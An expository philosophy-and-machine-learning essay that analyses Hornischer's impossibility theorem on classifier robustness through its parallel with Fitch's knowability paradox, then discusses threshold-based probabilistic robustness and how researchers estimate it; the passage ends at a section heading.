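Moore-closure is the principle that if φ is in T, then T also contains a behaviour ψ equivalent to the dual Moore sentence, φ ∨ □¬φ. This sentence is true when the classifier either shows φ or robustly does not, in which case nobody can trick it into φ. Hornischer argues that we trust a classifier's 7s only if we have some assurance that a slight change cannot easily produce one, and that this assurance also gives us reason to trust the dual Moore sentence.

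"Trick" is a loaded word here. Let □φ require φ at an input and at its neighbours on the row. The dual Moore sentence of "it outputs p" then fails at inputs 25 and 51, where the classifier outputs "not p" but outputs p at a neighbouring input. In both cases, p is the right answer for that neighbour. Even a perfect classifier would count as open to tricking at 51.

### The proof

Hornischer's Theorem 2 is that Weak-factivity, Robustness, Countermodels and Moore-closure imply

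◇φ ↔ □φ, for every φ in T.

Let φ be any behaviour in T. The proof begins by supposing that someone can trick the classifier into φ on some input.

| Line | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ¬φ ∧ ¬□¬φ | supposition about some input |
| 2 | ¬ψ | Moore-closure: T contains a ψ equivalent to φ ∨ □¬φ, which line 1 denies |
| 3 | E□¬ψ | Countermodels, for ψ |
| 4 | E□(¬φ ∧ ¬□¬φ) | ¬ψ is equivalent to the statement in line 1 |
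| 5 | E(□¬φ ∧ □¬□¬φ) | if a conjunction is robust, so is each part |
| 6 | E(□¬φ ∧ ¬□¬φ) | Weak-factivity: □◇φ → ◇φ |
| 7 | contradiction | no input satisfies both parts of line 6 |
| 8 | ¬φ → □¬φ | lines 1 to 7 |
| 9 | ◇φ → φ | line 8, turned round |
| 10 | φ → □φ | Robustness |
| 11 | □φ → ◇φ | Weak-factivity |
| 12 | ◇φ ↔ □φ | lines 9, 10 and 11 |

The contradiction comes mostly from line 3, which applies Countermodels to ψ. Countermodels covers everything in T, and Moore-closure puts ψ in T. The principle seemed reasonable for "it outputs 7", where a clear 2 is a good counterexample. A good counterexample to ψ would be an input on which someone can *robustly* trick the classifier into φ, and no such input exists. If "persists" again means "holds in every nearby case", φ would have to be absent from every nearby case, so no nearby case could be used to trick the classifier. On the row,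 tricking is possible only at inputs 25 and 51, and neither has a neighbour where it is also possible.

Line 12 implies that at each input, either a trustworthy behaviour φ persists (□φ) or its absence does (□¬φ), but not both. Lines 9 to 11 also make φ equivalent to both □φ and ◇φ. If "persists" means "holds in every nearby case", φ has the same truth value in neighbouring cases, so it cannot change anywhere along a chain of nearby cases.

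This is still not the same as being constant over all inputs, since φ may differ between inputs that no chain connects.

When the distance is fixed and T is the set of all globally robust behaviours, the four principles hold, and the result about chains of small steps follows as a special case. Hornischer takes the fact that they hold here as support for the principles, but the support is fairly weak because every behaviour in T is already constant within each cluster. The dual Moore sentence of such a behaviour is true on every input, so it could hardly fail to be robust.

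### The logic behind the proof

The proof uses classical logic, some harmless rules for E, and two rules for □. One rule lets us exchange equivalent behaviours after a box, as in line 4. The other lets us split a robust conjunction, as in line 5:

□(φ ∧ ψ) → (□φ ∧ □ψ).

Together they imply a modest form of closure, in which robustness passes from a single behaviour to its consequences. If φ → ψ is a law, then φ is equivalent to φ ∧ ψ, so wherever φ is robust, ψ is robust too.

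The proof uses the splitting rule, which takes □(φ ∧ ψ) to □φ and □ψ, but never the converse. The converse can fail on a probabilistic reading, because each of two behaviours may hold on enough nearby cases while their combination does not. Since the proof doesn't use the converse, rejecting it does not let a defender of probabilistic robustness escape the theorem. The splitting rule is much harder to reject, because each part holds wherever the conjunction holds and is therefore at least as probable.

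### Where the argument comes from

The proof adapts Fitch's paradox of knowability, an argument against the view that every truth is knowable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitch’s Paradox of Knowability* (2002), Alonzo Church, as an anonymous referee, sent Frederic Fitch the earliest version in 1945, and Fitch published the result in 1963. Historians identified Church as the referee only in 2005.

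Suppose that every truth is knowable, and that a fragment of Roman pottery lies at a certain spot, though nobody ever knows it is there. Then someone could know both that the fragment is there and that nobody ever knows it is there. That person would know that the fragment is there. But what people know is true, so it would also be true that nobody ever knows it is there. This is a contradiction, so if every truth is knowable, there are no unknown truths.

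Hornischer keeps the structure of this argument and changes what the symbols mean.

| Fitch's paradox | Theorem 2 |
|---|---|
| p is true | the classifier does not show φ |
| somebody at some time knows p | the absence of φ is robust |
| it is possible that … | on some input … |
| every truth is knowable | Countermodels |
| p is true and nobody ever knows it | φ is absent, but not robustly |
| every truth is known | wherever φ is absent, it is robustly absent |

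The last row corresponds to line 8 of the proof. Robustness then implies the converse, that if φ is present, it is robustly present.

Philosophers disagree about what Fitch's argument shows. Williamson considers it an embarrassment for theories on which all truths are knowable, but not a paradox, because common sense never held that all truths are knowable. Others find it paradoxical that such a short proof should eliminate the difference between "every truth is knowable" and "every truth is known". On Williamson's view, the natural response to Theorem 2 would be to give up Countermodels, the counterpart of the knowability principle. But the other principles also deserve consideration.

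### Giving up Factivity or Robustness

Rejecting Factivity is not enough, because Weak-factivity also leads to the conclusion. One would have to find a reading of □ on which even Weak-factivity fails, and the original paradox suggests that this might not help either. In *Fitch's Paradox and Level-Bridging Principles*, San shows that Fitch's conclusion does not need the assumption that knowledge implies truth, or even the counterpart of □◇φ → ◇φ. Any of a family of weaker assumptions is enough. This makes Factivity look less like the source of the problem, though San's result is about knowledge, and one would still have to check which of its assumptions are plausible for classifiers.

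Even if we reject Robustness, the other three principles still imply that wherever φ is absent, it is robustly absent, because lines 1 to 9 of the proof do not use Robustness. Rejecting it may seem more promising because φ → □φ is a demanding condition. The classifier on the row outputs p on 49 inputs, and this output persists at 46 of them, but one might still call the classifier trustworthy.

If nearness is mutual and "persists" means "holds in every nearby case", this is enough to remove the boundary. Suppose the classifier showed φ on one input but not on its neighbour. The absence of φ at the neighbour would be robust, so φ would have to be absent on the original input too. φ therefore cannot change between neighbours, even if φ itself is not required to be robust.

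On the non-uniform reading, there can still be a boundary without Robustness. The earlier program, which outputs "yes" on numbers below 0.5 and "no" from 0.5 upwards, is an example. The absence of "no" is robust wherever it occurs, but "no" itself is fragile at 0.5. This is the wrong way round if "no" is the behaviour we want to call trustworthy.

### Giving up Countermodels or Moore-closure

Hornischer tentatively favours giving up Countermodels, because it fails on the non-uniform reading. Let T contain every behaviour that is globally robust in that sense, so that each corresponds to an open set of inputs. Factivity and Robustness clearly hold. Moore-closure also holds, because if the inputs that show φ form an open set, so do the inputs where φ is robustly absent, and the union of two open sets is open.

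Let φ be "it outputs yes" for the program with the cut-off at 0.5. Countermodels is true for φ, because the program robustly fails to output "yes" on 0.7, but it is false for the dual Moore sentence ψ. That sentence is true at every number below 0.5, where the program outputs "yes", and at every number above 0.5, where it robustly does not. It fails only at 0.5, where the output is "no" but an arbitrarily small decrease in the input turns it into "yes". Since a robust failure would need an interval of such numbers, ψ never robustly fails.

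The same reasoning works for any robust behaviour with a boundary, in any number of dimensions. The inputs where someone can trick the classifier into φ are exactly the boundary of the region that shows φ. Because this region is open, its boundary lies outside it, but every neighbourhood of a boundary point overlaps it. A non-empty open set inside the boundary would therefore contain inputs that show φ, which is impossible. So the boundary has no interior, and ψ never fails robustly. Hornischer adds that ψ holds on "generic" inputs, meaning that the inputs where it is true form an open set that comes arbitrarily close to every input.

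One can also keep Countermodels and give up Moore-closure. In a footnote, Hornischer considers allowing only *regular* open sets into T. An open set is regular if we get the same set back when we add its boundary and then keep only the points that have some margin around them within the enlarged set. The set of numbers below 0.5 is regular, but the set of all numbers except 0.5 is not, because adding the boundary fills the hole and the second step does not reopen it.

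This requirement restores Countermodels. If a behaviour in T were absent somewhere but robustly absent nowhere, the inputs that show it would come arbitrarily close to every input. Adding their boundary would then produce the whole space, so the set would not be regular. But Moore-closure now fails, because ψ in the example holds on every number except 0.5, and the requirement excludes such sets.

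Giving up Moore-closure seems the smaller loss. We have good reason to want clear counterexamples to "it outputs 7", and regular open sets provide them. Our reason to include the dual Moore sentence in T is less direct. Given Robustness, including it means that if nobody can trick the classifier on a picture, nobody can trick it on nearby pictures either. We might be right to trust a classifier's 7s even if this second kind of stability fails near the boundary.

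But the non-uniform reading is just as vacuous under either choice. The region where a badly trained network outputs "stop" ordinarily has no isolated holes, so the network will generally count as robust even if we require regular open sets.

### Borrowing replies to Fitch's paradox

Hornischer leaves open whether the solutions proposed for the original paradox would help here. The best known of those he mentions is Dorothy Edgington's, which distinguishes the situation in which someone knows something from the situation that the knowledge is about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person who still has her tooth and knows that she would be in pain if someone pulled it. Edgington's principle is that if p is actually true, then someone could know that p is *actually* true. Someone in a merely possible situation can then know, without contradiction, that nobody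 in the *actual* situation ever knows about the unnoticed fragment of pottery.

Williamson objects that it is unclear how a thinker in a merely possible situation could have thoughts about our situation in particular. This difficulty does not arise for classifiers, because we can identify an input by listing its pixel values. The counterpart of Edgington's principle would be that if the classifier does not show φ on input s, then there is some input at which the statement "it does not show φ *on s*" persists.

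Every classifier satisfies the amended principle. Whether the classifier shows φ on s does not depend on which input we are considering, so if it does, this is true in every nearby case of every input. Williamson has a related complaint about Edgington's original principle, that it covers only necessary truths because "actually p" is necessary if true. The principle still has some content for knowledge, since people do not know every necessary truth. Robustness, however, requires only persistence, and a fixed fact persists automatically. The amended principle avoids the contradiction, but it no longer requires a clear counterexample to anything.

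Changing the logic does not help much either. Williamson once suggested that defenders of knowability could adopt intuitionistic logic, in which a statement does not follow from the denial of its denial. An intuitionist can accept the proof up to line 7, including the conclusion that no input satisfies line 1, but cannot go on to line 8. This is a real option in the debate about knowledge, partly because nobody can point to a particular unknown truth without coming to know it. With a classifier, however, anyone can point to an input that satisfies line 1 by running the program on a borderline digit and then on the same digit with a slightly longer top stroke. The part of the proof that intuitionists accept therefore already conflicts with observation.

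Paraconsistent logics tolerate some contradictions, so they might allow line 6 to be true. JC Beall defends this reply for knowledge by citing the sentence "this sentence is unknown", which he takes to show that a complete description of human knowledge would be inconsistent. No comparable evidence exists for classifiers. On the strict reading, line 6 would mean that φ both is and is not absent from all the nearby cases of some input, although each run of the program either shows φ or does not. Hornischer notes that he and Franz Berto have interpreted relevant logic, another non-classical system, in terms of dynamical systems that include neural networks. Answering the theorem with such a logic would still require saying which line of the proof fails and why.

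The replies that restrict the knowability principle carry over best. Neil Tennant applies it only to statements that someone could know without contradiction. Michael Dummett applies it only to basic statements and builds up the truth of complex ones from them. We could similarly apply Countermodels only to behaviours that can be robustly absent without contradiction. This restriction allows "It outputs 7" but excludes its dual Moore sentence, so the proof stops at line 3.

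Critics of Tennant's restriction object that the only reason for it is to avoid the paradox. The objection has less force here, because the examples that made Countermodels attractive, the clear 2 and the black image, were counterexamples to ordinary classifications. Some newer versions of the paradox, which avoid Tennant's restriction, also lose their force. One by Berit Brogaard and Joe Salerno assumes that whatever someone could know is true. The counterpart for classifiers is that a behaviour robustly absent on one input is absent on all inputs. This is false for any classifier that sometimes outputs 7 but robustly does not output 7 on a clear 2.

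Restricting Countermodels does not help with uniform robustness, though, because the chain argument does not use that principle. Admitting a classifier with a decision boundary requires changing what the box means, for example by counting a behaviour as persistent when it holds in most nearby cases.

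## Requiring stability in most nearby cases

To define persistence in most nearby cases, Hornischer gives each input s its own probability measure M_s, which divides a total weight of 1 among the inputs. Inputs similar to s receive more of it and dissimilar ones less. The total weight of the inputs that show φ is the *weight of φ at s*, written M_s(φ). For a threshold τ between 0 and 1:

□φ holds at s if and only if M_s(φ) > τ.

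One motive is to soften the sharp cut-off of the uniform definition. With ε set to 0.1, a picture at a distance of 0.099 counts fully under that definition, while one at 0.101 is ignored. A normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on s makes the weight fall off gradually instead. Hornischer mentions 0.7 as a possible threshold, and he restricts the formal treatment to finitely many inputs to avoid the question of which sets have a probability. A function that assigns a probability measure to every state is called a Markov process, and it usually describes random movement from state to state. So □φ can be read to mean that, after one random step from s, φ holds with a probability above τ.

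*Belief as Willingness to Bet* (van Eijck and Renne, 2014) uses the same kind of threshold to define belief, and explains it by betting. Suppose τ is 2/3 and a $2 ticket pays $3 if φ holds after the random step. The expected gain from buying the ticket is 3M_s(φ) − 2 dollars, which is positive exactly when φ persists.

The diamond changes its meaning too. ◇φ says that the absence of φ does not persist, so the absence has a weight of at most τ, and φ itself has a weight of at least 1 − τ. With τ at 2/3, each input falls into one of three groups:

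- φ persists if its weight is above 2/3.
- The absence of φ persists if the weight of φ is below 1/3.
- Neither persists if the weight is anywhere from 1/3 to 2/3.

Below a threshold of one half, the first two groups overlap. At τ = 0.4, for example, a behaviour with a weight of 0.5 would persist, and so would its absence. Van Eijck and Renne set such low thresholds aside for this reason. Nothing persists at τ = 1, because no weight can exceed 1. If persistence instead requires a weight of at least τ, a threshold of 1 gives the ordinary box, apart from cases with probability zero, as *A vector logic for intensional formal semantics* (2026) points out.

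### Persisting where it is absent

High probability does not guarantee truth, so Factivity can fail, as it did at input 25 in the previous section. Van Eijck and Renne describe a race between three horses with equal chances. At a threshold of one half, a bettor believes that horse 1 will not win, because this has a probability of 2/3, and she believes it even in the situation where horse 1 wins.

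Whether this can happen depends on the weight M_s puts on s itself, which we call the *self-weight* of s. If φ fails at s, the weight of φ is at most one minus the self-weight. An absent behaviour therefore cannot persist if the self-weight is at least 1 − τ. If the self-weight is smaller, Factivity fails for any behaviour that holds on every input except s.

Hornischer's theorem needs only Weak-factivity, which consists of two laws. The law □φ → ◇φ holds whenever τ is at least one half. For the law □◇φ → ◇φ, he introduces a condition that he calls *τ-coherence*. For every set of inputs A and every input s:

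if M_s(A) > τ, then M_s({t : M_t(A) ≤ τ}) ≤ τ.

In other words, if A has a high weight at s, then the set of inputs at which A does not have a high weight must not have a high weight at s.

His example of a process that violates the condition has two states, a and b. A random step leads to the other state with probability 3/4 and back to the same state otherwise. Let τ be 2/3 and let A contain only b. Then A has a high weight at a (3/4) but a low weight at b (1/4). A step from a therefore has a 3/4 probability of leading to a state where A has a low weight.

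A self-weight of at least 1 − τ at every input prevents this. If A has a high weight at s, then s is not one of the inputs at which A has a low weight. The total weight of those inputs at s is therefore at most one minus the self-weight of s, which is at most τ. Hornischer considers the condition natural because an input should have a non-negligible degree of similarity to itself.

However, this condition is stronger than he needs, because it guarantees full Factivity. Weak-factivity makes a difference only when the self-weight is smaller and something else ensures τ-coherence.

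His second motivating example has such a source. A language model generates text by repeatedly drawing the next word at random. A state consists of a prompt, such as a request for an interesting fact about Paris, and one answer. The nearby cases are all the answers the model could have generated from that prompt, weighted by their probabilities. Two states with the same prompt then have the same measure, so a behaviour persists at both or at neither. If A has a high weight at one state, it has a high weight at every state a step can reach, and τ-coherence holds even if each answer is very improbable. But factivity fails, because if most possible answers mention Paris, "it mentions Paris" persists even at an answer that does not.

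In Van Eijck and Renne's models, too, situations that the bettor cannot tell apart share one measure. *The Relationship between Knowledge, Belief and Certainty* (2013) connects this kind of sharing to Miller's principle, which is roughly that the probability of φ, given that φ has probability r, is r.

Shared measures suit a bettor or a fixed prompt, but not the inputs of a classifier. If all inputs had the same measure, a behaviour would persist everywhere or nowhere, and the requirement would be redundant. A useful definition needs measures that differ between inputs, which makes the self-weight important.

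### The theorem with a threshold

Corollary 3 applies the impossibility theorem to this definition when τ is at least one half and there are finitely many inputs. Let T again be the set of trustworthy behaviours. If Weak-factivity, Robustness, Countermodels and Moore-closure all hold, then no behaviour φ in T has a weight from 1 − τ to τ at any input.

The conclusion is again ◇φ ↔ □φ, now stated in terms of weights. A threshold of τ = 0.5 rules out only a weight of exactly 0.5, while τ = 0.99 rules out every weight from 0.01 to 0.99.

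Hornischer uses another process with two states, a and b, to show that one can avoid the conclusion by giving up a principle. As before, τ = 2/3. The only behaviour in T is p, which holds at a and fails at b.

| From | Weight on a | Weight on b | Weight of p | Does p persist? | Does its absence persist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 | yes | no |
| b | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | no | no |

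Robustness holds because p persists at a, the only state where p is present. Weak-factivity holds because both self-weights are above 1/3. Moore-closure holds because the absence of p never persists, so the dual Moore sentence "p, or robustly not p" is equivalent to p. But p has a weight of 1/2 at b, which is within the excluded range, so Countermodels must fail. It does fail, because p is absent at b but not robustly absent at any state.

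This settles the logical question, but the example is a poor model of a robust classifier. The self-weight of a is 3/4, which exceeds the threshold, so every behaviour that holds at a persists there, whatever happens at b. The example also violates Countermodels for p itself, which is an ordinary classification, and the principle was most plausible for ordinary classifications.

### One mistake on the row

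The row of 100 inputs, with its one mistake on input 25, gives a better example. Each input has self-weight w and puts weight (1 − w)/2 on each of its two neighbours. Inputs 1 and 100 have only one neighbour, so the missing (1 − w)/2 goes to their self-weight. With w = 1/2, a random step from any other input stays put half the time and otherwise goes left or right with equal probability. Let τ = 2/3 again.

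| Input | Output | Weight of p | Does p persist? | Does its absence persist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 23 | p | 1 | yes | no |
| 24 | p | 3/4 | yes | no |
| 25 | not p | 1/2 | no | no |
| 26 | p | 3/4 | yes | no |
| 27 to 49 | p | 1 | yes | no |
| 50 | p | 3/4 | yes | no |
| 51 | not p | 1/4 | no | yes |
| 52 to 100 | not p | 0 | no | yes |

The output p persists at every input where the classifier gives it, so p is globally robust. Inputs 24, 26 and 50 violated the uniform requirement but pass this one, because a step from any of them has only a one-in-four chance of reaching an input with a different output. The requirement tolerates both the mistake on input 25 and the correct change of output after input 50. It does not admit everything, because the self-weight alone is below the threshold. An input with output p passes only if at least one neighbour also has that output.

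Countermodels holds for p, because inputs 51 to 100 are all clear counterexamples. It fails for the dual Moore sentence, which is false only at input 25, where p is absent but not robustly absent. The weight of the sentence's falsehood is 1/2 at input 25 and 1/4 at each neighbour. It never exceeds 2/3, so the sentence does not robustly fail at any input.

If T contains only p and its dual Moore sentence, the other principles hold. The dual Moore sentence persists wherever it is true, including at inputs 24 and 26, where its weight is 3/4. It also never robustly fails, so it is equivalent to its own dual Moore sentence, and T needs no further members. The row violates Countermodels only for the dual Moore sentence, the case in which that principle has the least support.

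However, the requirement for p tolerates an isolated input where p is missing but not one where p appears wrongly. If the classifier had made its one mistake on input 75, by outputting p there, p would not have been globally robust. The behaviour "it outputs not p" is not globally robust either, because it holds at input 25 with a weight of only 1/2. This asymmetry suits someone who acts only when p appears, since a missing p does not mislead them. It can still mislead a user who relies on both outputs.

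### A second mistake next to the first

Suppose the classifier also gets input 26 wrong, so it outputs "not p" on both 25 and 26. At each of these inputs, p now has weight 1/4, because the classifier outputs p on only one neighbour. The absence of p persists there, and the mistake is itself robust. At inputs 24 and 27, p still has weight 3/4, so p remains globally robust, though accuracy has fallen from 99% to 98%.

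No input now has a weight from 1/3 to 2/3 for p, so ◇p and □p have the same truth value at every input in the row. The dual Moore sentence is true everywhere. If T contains p and this sentence, all four principles hold and the classifier is "trivial" in the sense of Corollary 3, even though its output changes three times along the row.

A perfect classifier is trivial in the same sense. Its p drops from 3/4 at input 50 to 1/4 at input 51, crossing the excluded range in a single step. The theorem's conclusion therefore holds for the perfect classifier and the one with two adjacent mistakes, but not for the one with a single isolated mistake. So a classifier can be trivial in this sense without being useless.

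When persistence required φ in *every* nearby case, the coincidence of □φ and ◇φ meant that no decision boundary could separate neighbours. With a threshold, the coincidence only forces the weight of φ to skip a range of values, which is possible when the inputs are separate points with enough self-weight. Corollary 3 is correct but weaker than collapse, and one could accept all four principles while still having classifiers that distinguish between inputs.

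### How much weight the actual input can carry

The choice w = 1/2 worked, but other choices do not. Consider the last input before the output changes, such as input 50. It shows the behaviour, and so does one neighbour, which gives a total weight of

w + (1 − w)/2 = (1 + w)/2.

This exceeds τ exactly when w > 2τ − 1. Otherwise, no boundary can meet the requirement, and only behaviour that is constant along the row is globally robust. The requirement then becomes trivial, as the uniform one did.

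An isolated input, which shows a behaviour that neither neighbour shows, has weight w. If w > τ, even this input passes, so every behaviour of every classifier is globally robust and the requirement is vacuous. The usable values of w therefore satisfy 2τ − 1 < w ≤ τ.

| Threshold τ | Collapse | Usable range | Vacuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | w up to 1/3 | above 1/3, up to 2/3 | w above 2/3 |
| 0.9 | w up to 0.8 | above 0.8, up to 0.9 | w above 0.9 |
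| 0.99 | w up to 0.98 | above 0.98, up to 0.99 | w above 0.99 |

The width of the range is τ − (2τ − 1) = 1 − τ, which is the tolerance, so a stricter threshold makes the range narrower. At τ = 0.99, the requirement collapses when w = 0.98 and is vacuous when w = 0.991.

Hornischer presents probabilistic robustness as weaker than the uniform notion and stronger than the non-uniform one. He argues that it does not make every classifier robust, since an input close to the boundary may have considerable weight on the other side. The calculation supports him within the usable range, but above that range every classifier counts as robust.

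Inside the range, the exact values of w and τ do not matter on the row. A behaviour is globally robust if and only if every input that shows it either has a neighbour that also shows it or lies at the end of the row. A bad classifier can satisfy this condition. For example, one that repeats the pattern p, p, not p, not p along the whole row is 52% accurate, and both of its outputs are globally robust.

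### How many of the other cases must agree

The problem is not just that the row has so few neighbours per input. Let q be the share of the remaining weight, leaving out s itself, that falls on inputs with the same behaviour. The behaviour persists if w + (1 − w)q > τ, or

q > (τ − w)/(1 − w).

With w = 1/2 and τ = 2/3, the right-hand side is 1/3. Requiring agreement in two thirds of the nearby cases therefore means requiring it in just over a third of the *other* nearby cases, because the actual input carries half the weight. With τ = 0.99 and w = 0.985, the required share is again 1/3, even though the threshold is much higher.

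At a straight boundary, about half of the weight on the other nearby cases falls on the far side. An input at the boundary can therefore pass only if the required share of that weight is below one half, which is equivalent to w > 2τ − 1. This holds however widely the weight is spread, as long as it is symmetric. A requirement that lets a perfect classifier change its output at a straight boundary must therefore also accept behaviour that disappears in half of the other nearby cases.

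Such a requirement excludes very little. Suppose a coin toss determines the classifier's output for each input in a row. Each input has a self-weight of 1/2, and 200 other nearby cases share the remaining weight equally. At τ = 2/3, an input fails only if fewer than a third of those cases have the same output as it does, and the chance of that is roughly one in a million. The classifier will therefore almost always be globally robust in both outputs, unless the row is very long.

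Boundaries with corners narrow the range further. If a region of inputs in the plane has a right-angled corner and the weight around an input is spread evenly in all directions, only a quarter of the weight around the corner lies inside the region. With τ = 2/3, an input at the corner passes only if w exceeds 5/9, so the usable range of w shrinks from between 1/3 and 2/3 to between 5/9 and 2/3.

### Weighting by a bell curve

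A normal distribution, by contrast, puts no weight on any single point, so the self-weight is zero even though the curve is highest at s. Hornischer is right that an input is similar to itself, but this does not imply a positive self-weight. An input can be more similar to itself than to anything else and still receive a negligible share of the probability when countless other inputs are almost as similar.

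Suppose the boundary is flat. A bell curve centred on the boundary puts exactly half of its weight on each side. As the centre moves into the behaviour, the behaviour's weight rises to 2/3 at 0.43 standard deviations from the boundary and to 0.99 at 2.33 standard deviations. For any threshold above one half, inputs too close to the boundary fail, so the behaviour is not globally robust. At a threshold of exactly one half, the behaviour can still be globally robust if the inputs on the boundary itself have the other output.

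The bell curve does tolerate small gaps. If a classifier on the number line outputs p everywhere except on an interval half a standard deviation long, p has a weight of about 0.81 just outside the interval, so p is globally robust at τ = 2/3. If the interval is a full standard deviation long, the weight drops to about 0.66 and p is no longer globally robust. So this weighting tolerates an isolated mistake, as the row did, but not the change of output at a flat class boundary, which even a perfect classifier must have.

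A classifier with a curved boundary can sometimes meet the requirement for one output, as the short interval shows, but never for both. The weight of φ under a bell curve changes continuously as the input moves. If both φ and its absence were globally robust, this weight would be above τ at inputs on one side of the boundary and below 1 − τ at inputs arbitrarily close by on the other. That is impossible when τ is above 1/2, because the weight would have to jump. On the row, however, a perfect classifier with w = 1/2 is robust in both outputs.

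Corollary 3 does not automatically carry over to the bell curve either. It covers only finitely many inputs, and a normal distribution also violates τ-coherence. For example, on the number line with a standard deviation of 1, let A be the interval from −0.98 to 0.98. At 0, the weight of A is about 0.673, just above 2/3. At any input more than about 0.16 away from 0, the weight of A is below 2/3, and these inputs make up 87% of the weight at 0. A sufficiently fine grid of finitely many points gives the same result, so the violation does not depend on having infinitely many inputs.

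The row and the bell curve are two ends of one scale, which measures how finely the inputs are spaced relative to the noise. If we add normally distributed noise to an input's position on the row and round to the nearest whole number, a standard deviation of about 0.74 steps gives a self-weight of 1/2. At τ = 2/3, the usable range corresponds to standard deviations from about 0.52 to just under 1.16 steps. If we then replace each input with ten, without changing the classifier or the noise, the self-weight falls to about 0.05 and the weight at a boundary to about 0.53, so a perfect classifier fails.

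For images, a large self-weight would be hard to justify as a description of noise. An MNIST image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels. If each pixel independently keeps its exact value with a probability of 99%, the whole image stays the same with a probability of about 0.04%. One can still set the self-weight to 1/2 by stipulating that half of the nearby cases are exact repetitions, but the robustness at the boundary then comes from that stipulation.

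If the self-weight is small or zero and the threshold is above one half, some inputs beside a flat boundary will always fail. A classifier can then be locally robust on most of its inputs, but requiring robustness at every input where it shows the behaviour is too strong. The alternative is to allow a second kind of exception, letting some inputs fail, and to measure how often a randomly drawn input falls within the fragile band beside the boundary.

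## How machine learning defines, measures and trains for it

Researchers in machine learning usually let some inputs fail. They test one input at a time and report the share of inputs that pass. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, give the standard version of the test. Let x be an input with true label y, and let δ (delta) be a random change drawn from a chosen distribution. In their experiments on small colour pictures, δ shifts every pixel value independently and uniformly by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps. The error rate at x is

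e(x) = the probability that the classifier's output on x + δ differs from y.

The classifier is probabilistically robust at x, with tolerance ρ (rho), if e(x) ≤ ρ.

Except in cases of exact equality, this is Hornischer's threshold definition with τ = 1 − ρ, applied to the behaviour "it outputs y". Because y is the true label, a wrong output does not pass even if it stays the same under small changes. The definition also assumes that y is still the correct label for the changed picture. That is reasonable for faint noise, but the altered digits of Tramèr and colleagues show that it can fail for larger changes. Inputs right next to a decision boundary still usually fail when the tolerance is small, but each failure lowers the score only a little.

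Two older scores use the same changes in other ways.

| Score | How to compute it |
|---|---|
| Mean accuracy under noise | the average of 1 − e(x) over the inputs |
| Probabilistic accuracy at tolerance ρ | the share of inputs with e(x) ≤ ρ |
| Worst-case accuracy | the share of inputs on which no allowed change produces a wrong label |

A network's probabilistic accuracy can be much higher than its worst-case accuracy. Robey and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way. Its mean accuracy under noise was 91.3%, and its probabilistic accuracy at a tolerance of 1% was 79.2%. Under attack, it kept the right label on only 1.25% of the pictures. The attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), changes a picture in small steps that raise the network's loss (a number that measures how badly the output fits the true label) and keeps the total change within the limit. Since PGD can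 miss errors, the true worst-case accuracy may be lower.

### Two classifiers that err equally often

Probabilistic accuracy cannot be worked out from mean accuracy, because classifiers with the same mean accuracy can distribute their errors differently. For example, two classifiers can each err on 5% of nearby cases overall, where the first errs on 5% of the cases around every input and the second errs on all the cases around 5% of the inputs and on none elsewhere.

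| Where the errors are | Mean accuracy under noise | Score at tolerance 10% | Score at tolerance 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly | 95% | 100% | 0% |
| Concentrated on 5% of inputs | 95% | 95% | 95% |

So the score is not redundant. But reducing ρ from 10% to 1% makes the test stricter and also reverses the ranking of the classifiers. At 10%, the spread errors don't count at all, while the concentrated ones count in full. At 1%, the spread errors make their classifier fail at every input.

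Which ranking is right depends on the use. Suppose a car takes 21 pictures of each sign, and the noise in each picture is independent of the others. If one wrong label is enough to make the car brake, it brakes in error at 66% of signs with the classifier whose errors are spread out, and at 5% with the one whose errors are concentrated. If the car takes a majority vote instead, the first classifier gets about one sign in a billion wrong, while the second still gets 5% wrong. Choosing ρ sensibly therefore requires knowing how often the system sees the same object and how it uses the resulting labels.

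Mean accuracy puts some limit on the score. If a share f of the inputs have error rates above ρ, those inputs contribute more than fρ to the average error, so f is less than the average error divided by ρ. With an average error of 5% and a tolerance of 10%, fewer than half of the inputs can fail. With a tolerance of 1%, the limit is 500%, which excludes nothing. The same is true of any tolerance smaller than the average error.

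Real classifiers can also be close to the concentrated case, and then the score reveals little beyond their clean accuracy. One of the networks that Robey and colleagues tested was adversarially trained, meaning that it learned from PGD-attacked versions of every training picture. It was right on 84.4% of clean pictures and 84.2% of noisy ones, and its probabilistic accuracy was 83.2% at a tolerance of 10% and 82.3% at 1%. The ordinarily trained network had a clean accuracy of 94.4%, but its probabilistic accuracy at a tolerance of 1% was 15 points lower.

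### How many trials a small tolerance needs

Nobody can compute e(x) exactly for a large network, so researchers draw random changes and count failures. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no failure in N independent trials is (1 − p)^N. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the largest error rate that still has a 5% chance of going unnoticed. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, the answer for small p is

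p ≈ 3/N.

After N trials without a failure, the error rate is below about 3/N with 95% confidence. Confirming a tolerance of 1% at that confidence takes about 300 trials without a failure, and confirming one in a million takes about three million. If there is a single failure, the bound rises to about 4.7/N.

Robey and colleagues drew 100 changes per picture, as did Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) in *PRBench*, the largest comparison of training methods for probabilistic robustness. Both report scores at a tolerance of 1%, in effect counting the pictures on which the network fails at most once in 100 trials. But even zero failures in 100 trials only bounds the error rate at 3%, and a picture with a true error rate of 2% passes this test about 40% of the time. Averages over a whole test set are much more precise, since 10,000 pictures with 100 changes each make a million trials. The figures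 can therefore support a comparison between two networks, but not a claim that a particular picture is safe at 1%.

For small tolerances, plain counting becomes impractical. Three million trials for each of 10,000 pictures would mean running the network thirty billion times. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* that the first study to define probabilistic robustness formally, by Webb and colleagues, addressed this problem with multi-level splitting, which breaks one rare event into a series of less rare ones. For a classifier, one can track the gap between the true label's score and the highest wrong score. Suppose one change in ten narrows the gap to a first level, one in ten of those narrows it to a second, and so on, with an actual error at the sixth level. The error rate is then 0.1 to the sixth power, or one in a million, and each factor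 is large enough to estimate from a modest sample. The assurance is weaker than that of the 3/N rule, which holds wherever the errors are. Multi-level splitting finds later levels by varying changes that reached earlier ones, so it can miss a separate pocket of errors that it never came near.

### Calculating the probability instead

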